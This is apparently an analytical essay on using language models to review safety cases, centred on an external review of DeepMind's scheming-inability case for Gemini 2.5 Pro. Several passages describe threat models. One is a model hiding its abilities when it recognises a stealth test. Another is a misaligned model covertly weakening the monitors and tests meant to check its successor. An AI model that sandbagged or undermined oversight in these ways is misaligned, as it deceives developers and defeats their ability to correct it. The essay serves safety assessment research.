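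The table uses four of SCSC's attributes for argument criticism. The comments on papers and pumps are invented. The last column contains doubts that Barrett and colleagues raised in their external review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that case is about situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and its ability to act on that knowledge.

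| Attribute | Machine-learning paper | Infusion pump | DeepMind's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The test set has only short texts | The tests used only new batteries | Most tests last one session, so they miss awareness that builds up over several |
| Dependency | All three test sets come from one website | Both alarm tests used the same faulty timer | Nine of the 11 awareness tests follow one pattern |
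| Relevance | The results are for an older model | The tests used the previous alarm software | The tests mainly cover the model alone, not the system around it |
| Robustness | The gain is smaller than the variation between runs | The alarm only just meets its time limit | The human results used for comparison are few and noisy |

The gains may carry over most easily to safety cases for frontier AI. Much of the evidence in these cases comes from tests of language models, which many machine-learning papers also study, and DeepMind published its case in a research paper. For a model trained on conference reviews, DeepMind's case is therefore probably closer to the training data than a railway's is.

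Some results from other fields suggest that the gains from fine-tuning may carry over. Training CriticGPT on planted bugs also helped it with naturally occurring ones, and the railway study found its small gain on a project outside the training data. The gains from retrieval should carry over even more easily, since retrieval depends more on having the right documents than on training for the task.

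### Trained judges on unfamiliar tasks

However, paper reviewers and safety assessors can raise the same doubts and still differ on which ones matter. A conference reviewer decides whether a paper is worth publishing, while a safety assessor decides whether a doubt leaves too much risk, which depends on how much harm a failure could do. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers judge this for themselves, from the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it, and how well anyone could control it once it began. Paper reviews contain almost no examples of that judgement, so a model trained on them might raise all the right objections to a pump but fail to identify which ones should stop its sale.

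In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier generation of trained judges, open models fine-tuned to grade other models' answers. They found that these judges could beat GPT-4 on test sets similar to their training data but generalised less well, and concluded that each was really a classifier for one task.

The tests from 2026 are no more encouraging. OpenReviewer missed nearly all the planted errors even in machine learning, the field it was trained for, so its skill at writing like a reviewer did not carry over to finding errors. A detector trained on one project's planted errors missed nearly all the errors planted by another project. The model fine-tuned for nuclear operators' exams did unusually badly on one of the papers.

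Only the nuclear study tested the same model before and after training, so the other two results may just reflect weak starting models. Nobody appears to have measured transfer to safety cases, which would require training a model on papers or code, testing it on safety cases, and comparing it with the original model given a good prompt.

### What tests on assurance cases have covered

By May 2025, Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA, had found 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Seven proposed using models to write arguments, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal language, with some proposing more than one use. Only eight described a test of the idea, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none showed an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any domain.

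Four of the works tested a model's knowledge of notation. One group asked 19 questions, including how many elements a goal structure has and whether a parent element can have several children. Graydon and Lehman object that online manuals contain the answers. Knowing the shapes in a diagram is also very different from being able to judge its argument.

Six works checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for every defeater it could find. An assurance case for the protection system of CERN's collider supplied 61 claims and 103 human-written defeaters, and a fragment about a small drone's battery supplied six claims and 20 defeaters. Two researchers compared GPT-3.5's defeaters with the human ones and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.81). In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than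 half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123 overall.

Graydon and Lehman suspect that models in such tests may be repeating published examples from their training data. That could be true of the collider case, but it is a poor explanation for the drone case, because GPT-3.5 did about as well on it even though Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written it.

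A stronger objection is that these are small academic examples, far simpler than what aviation standards demand. GPT-3.5 received a single claim without the evidence or the rest of the argument. It could list reasons to doubt the claim, but it could not check whether the case already addressed them, which argument review requires. Gohar and Lutz leave this for future work. Generic doubts also score well on such a test, because a doubt like "The sensors may not be properly calibrated" will match something in almost any case that involves sensors. Gohar and Lutz do not report how many of GPT-3.5's defeaters were worthless, although they mention far-fetched ones about budget constraints.

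The 17 misses are more informative than the matches. GPT-3.5 had trouble with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. One claim assumed that the controllers that decide whether the collider's beam may run should monitor for the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal, since another one at a similar frequency might make the controllers permit the beam by mistake. GPT-3.5 did not generate this defeater. The old batteries in the pump example are the same kind of problem, because the test report doesn't mention that age matters.

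Gohar and Lutz suggest giving the model outside knowledge and fine-tuning it on assurance cases. Neither method would clearly have produced the question about the signal. A manual for the controllers would probably describe the 10 MHz signal as the one to watch, so retrieving it would seem to confirm the assumption.

GPT-3.5 also proposed five sensible defeaters that the researchers had overlooked for the drone, including attacks by birds, which do happen. But a bird attack is a hazard, and Graydon and Lehman note that many published "defeaters" are failure conditions of this sort. They ask whether searching for defeaters adds anything to an ordinary hazard analysis. They also ask what models should be compared against. If models have learned common patterns of defeaters, engineers could use a checklist of the same patterns, so a trained model should have to outperform a person with a checklist.

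Later evidence weakens one of their arguments, that models would struggle with unusual cases because they reproduce patterns without understanding the principles behind them. GPT-5.5 found about 60% of newly planted errors in research papers from a one-sentence request, which is hard to explain as repetition. Their complaint about the tests has held up better, because Yu and colleagues' later experiment still used small cases, and Viger and colleagues used their large industrial cases only to generate objections, not to judge whether the whole argument succeeds.

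### Supervising a model's review

If the skill does transfer, the assessor's job changes from reviewing the safety case to supervising a model's review, and Graydon and Lehman point out that nobody knows how well people do this. The assessor has to judge a list of findings and notice what is missing from it, whereas reviewing a safety case directly requires understanding the system well enough to see what is wrong. Graydon and Lehman argue that the thinking is the hard part of the work, and that automation can make people more tempted to skip it.

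In a safety case with 100 faults, suppose the assessor alone would find 60 and the model 50, and that they miss faults independently. If the assessor reads as carefully as before, together they find 100 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 80. If the assessor reads less carefully and would find only 20 without the model's list, together they find 100 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 60, no more than the assessor originally found alone. An assessor who only checks the model's list can find at most 50. Testing only the model's output cannot show which of these will happen.

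Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better*, describes using ChatGPT and Gemini to extract claims from a project report and look for defeaters. The models found the general class of the defeater that Bloomfield, who later helped review DeepMind's case, considered most important, but not the defeater itself. Bloomfield already knew what to look for, but a supervisor who did not might accept the general version without looking for the specific one.

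Bloomfield found that the exchange with the models supported understanding, but also called it "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can displace actual thinking. The British nuclear regulator's principles treat a safety case partly as a way to show that people understand the system. On that view, a correct review that nobody has thought through serves only part of the safety case's purpose.

Bloomfield also tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, using a method for counting fish. You catch some fish, tag them, release them, and see how many tagged ones turn up in the next catch. With lists of n₁ and n₂ defeaters that have m in common, the estimated total is

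N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Two lists of 40 items with 23 in common would give an estimated total of 40 × 40 / 23, or about 70, which is close to a rough estimate that Bloomfield presents as speculation. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but models trained on similar text tend to find the same things. If five of the 23 matches were due only to shared training data, the estimate should be 40 × 40 / 18, or about 89. Treating the lists as independent therefore makes the search look more complete than it is.

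A model's findings may be more useful if reviewers read them after forming their own view of the risks. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to do this before reading the developer's view, and each of them read DeepMind's case alone before they discussed it. In the user study that Viger describes, practitioners found machine-written defeaters especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass. About 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model, so each found some that the other missed. But those practitioners were developing assurance cases, and independent assessors may behave differently.

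### One use at a time

Viger's collaborators include Simon Diemert of Critical Systems Labs. They answer the sceptics by proposing to weigh the risks and benefits of each use separately with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering. The diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers against each in between.

Viger discusses using models to suggest defeaters and to identify the parts of a safety case that a design change affects. When a model suggests defeaters, the usual failure is a false objection. When it identifies affected parts, it can omit a critical one, and the engineer may then believe that part needs no attention. Tests of defeater suggestion should therefore count false objections, and tests of change analysis should count omissions. In early tests, models identified affected parts well when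 the change was tightly constrained, such as replacing every copy of one argument pattern.

Partial transfer might be enough for some uses in review but far too little for others. A model that finds 30% of the serious faults could well be worth having if it adds objections to a full human review. The same 30% would be alarming if the assessor used the model to choose which parts of the case to read.

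Other researchers also examine the use of models as itself a safety problem. *Culture Clashes* (2026) reviews possible uses across the engineering lifecycle and warns that the results may not be good enough for safety-critical work. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) calls for careful human oversight. That is sensible, but it depends on the human skill that Graydon and Lehman say nobody has measured.

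### How six people reviewed DeepMind's case

The external review of DeepMind's safety case shows concretely what a model would have to do. The case has two branches. The first is the claim that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is the claim, based on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The conclusion follows if both claims are true, so the reviewers had to challenge the claims themselves.

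*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review that used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. The reviewers read background material on safety cases, and then each wrote down doubts about DeepMind's case. They then split up the work. Some checked the logic, with one person on each branch, and then criticised each other's results. Others read the cited literature, worked out how harm might come about, or weighed the test results. The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion.

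They had no description of the system, so they drew their own, with 11 components including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself.

To weigh the evidence, they asked how much more likely a test result E would be if a claim C were true than if it were false:

LR = P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose each of the 11 awareness results were twice as likely if DeepMind's claim is true as if it is false. If the results were independent, they would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 2¹¹ = 2,048. Barrett and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests among the 11, which would reduce the factor to about 2³ = 8.

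The reviewers did not publish numbers of their own, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tests of stealth and awareness, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. The two people who weighed the evidence valued the exercise but did not find its output directly useful. If the benefit came from doing the work, a model that produces the finished result would not provide it.

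The reviewers concluded that, overall, the case had important gaps, given how much harm was at stake. They applied the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or meant it as research. It would have deserved a milder verdict as a research sketch. The reviewers also praised its clarity and openness about its own weaknesses.

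### What each finding required

The table sorts some of the findings by what a reviewer needed to reach them. Barrett and colleagues did not sort them this way, and no one appears to have published a test of retrieval or fine-tuning on this case, so the last two columns are judgements.

| Finding | What it required | Could retrieval help? | Could fine-tuning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | The case itself | Hardly | Hardly, since a good prompt should be enough |
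| Nine of the 11 awareness tests follow one pattern | The case itself | Hardly | Yes, since reviews of papers often raise such points |
| The case never defines "severe harm" | The case, then laws and official guidance to find a workable definition | Yes, for the definition | Hardly |
| It is unclear whether the case supported a release decision | DeepMind's safety framework and model card | Yes | Hardly |
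| A cited paper also describes failures that need no situational awareness | The cited paper | Yes, if the model has to read it | Perhaps, by teaching it to compare claims with sources |
| The CrowdStrike outage happened under ordinary oversight | Outside history, and seeing that it mattered | Only with a search for failures | Unclear |
| Prompts, memory and tools can supply awareness that the model lacks | Reasoning about the whole system | A little, with a system description | Unclear |
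| A model in use now could weaken the tools that will check its successor | Reasoning about the future | Hardly | Hardly, since so few examples exist |

Retrieval looks most useful in the middle of the table. For instance, the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths after looking up a New York law and British government guidance, both of which a search could have found in seconds.

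CrowdStrike is different because a current model almost certainly knows about the outage without searching. But the model has to connect a bad software update with the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. A search worded like the premise would not make that connection, for the same reasons that other counter-evidence is hard to retrieve.

DeepMind could also reply by narrowing the premise instead of dropping it, because its argument is about deliberate and covert harm and the outage was an accident. The reviewers' other main example falls below their own threshold for severe harm. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, less than half the threshold. A model could have caught this without retrieval or fine-tuning by comparing each example with the definition.

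Barrett and colleagues also list 20 defeaters against individual steps of the argument and mark the ten that DeepMind had already noted. A model could therefore match half of the expert list by copying the limitations DeepMind acknowledges in its paper, and that would look like a respectable result on a measure like CoDefeater's.

Of the other ten defeaters, roughly four require only a careful reading of the case, such as noticing that it assumes good oversight without giving evidence of it. One requires the cited literature. The remaining five require reasoning about how the system would work in practice, such as realizing that a leaked password could give a model access that it lacked the awareness to seek. The boundaries between these groups are debatable, but half of the new defeaters depend on something that is in neither the case nor the literature.

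Some of the human reviewers had never worked on a safety case before. They spent about a week on guidance, and the team then spotted many of the main problems on a first reading. Their preparation seems closer to giving a strong general model good instructions than to training a model on past reviews. But how much each person spotted clearly depended on their experience with AI, AI testing and safety assurance, which labelled reviews are supposed to pass on.

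At the end of the project, the team reviewed its first list of doubts and found several significant ones it had never followed up. One was that the case treats scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when a model may have it in part. A simple list of open issues would have prevented these oversights.

The review has been public since April 2026, so newer models may have been trained on it. This makes the case a poor test of whether they could have reached the same findings on their own.

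### Few standards and few past reviews

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Safety cases for frontier AI have attracted serious interest only since 2024, and much of the literature consists of sketches and templates. Public reviews are even rarer. The closest earlier work that Barrett and colleagues know of is two reviews of Anthropic risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A training set needs at least hundreds of examples.

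Existing guidance is contradictory. One influential paper on frontier AI recommends that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report repeats the advice. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases years ago and rejected them. A retrieval system that held all these documents could cite a reputable source for or against risk cases, depending on which chunk ranked higher.

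The two communities also disagree about what a safety case should contain. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI rely mostly on tests of the finished model. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. A model trained on existing AI safety cases would learn to treat the lack of a development history as normal. Feakins and colleagues represent established safety engineering, and AI developers may have good reasons to depart from it, but whoever builds the training set has to choose between the two approaches.

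Older standards can still help. One of the three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument is that testing a product is never enough without assurance of the process and organisation behind it. The reviewers took that principle from aviation, cars, nuclear power and medical devices, and a search could find it in any of those fields. Someone has to work out what it means for a language model, for example how much of the evidence still applies when the developer updates the model between major releases.

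Examples from past reviews would also go out of date quickly. DeepMind meant its case to cover successors for about four months. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, but Barrett and colleagues note that the company was working to improve some of them, because situational awareness and planning make a model more useful. A low score on a stealth test may be fair evidence that a weak model lacks the ability, but a stronger model could also score low because it recognised the test and hid what it could do. A reviewer fine-tuned on cases from 2025 might therefore learn to accept low scores that are no longer reliable evidence for newer models.

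AI models pose a further difficulty that pumps and railways do not. The reviewers worry that a misaligned model could quietly weaken the code, monitors and tests that its developer will use to check the next model. A language model that reviews safety cases would be another of those checks. If a developer used its own model to review a safety case, the case would need to include an argument for trusting that model.
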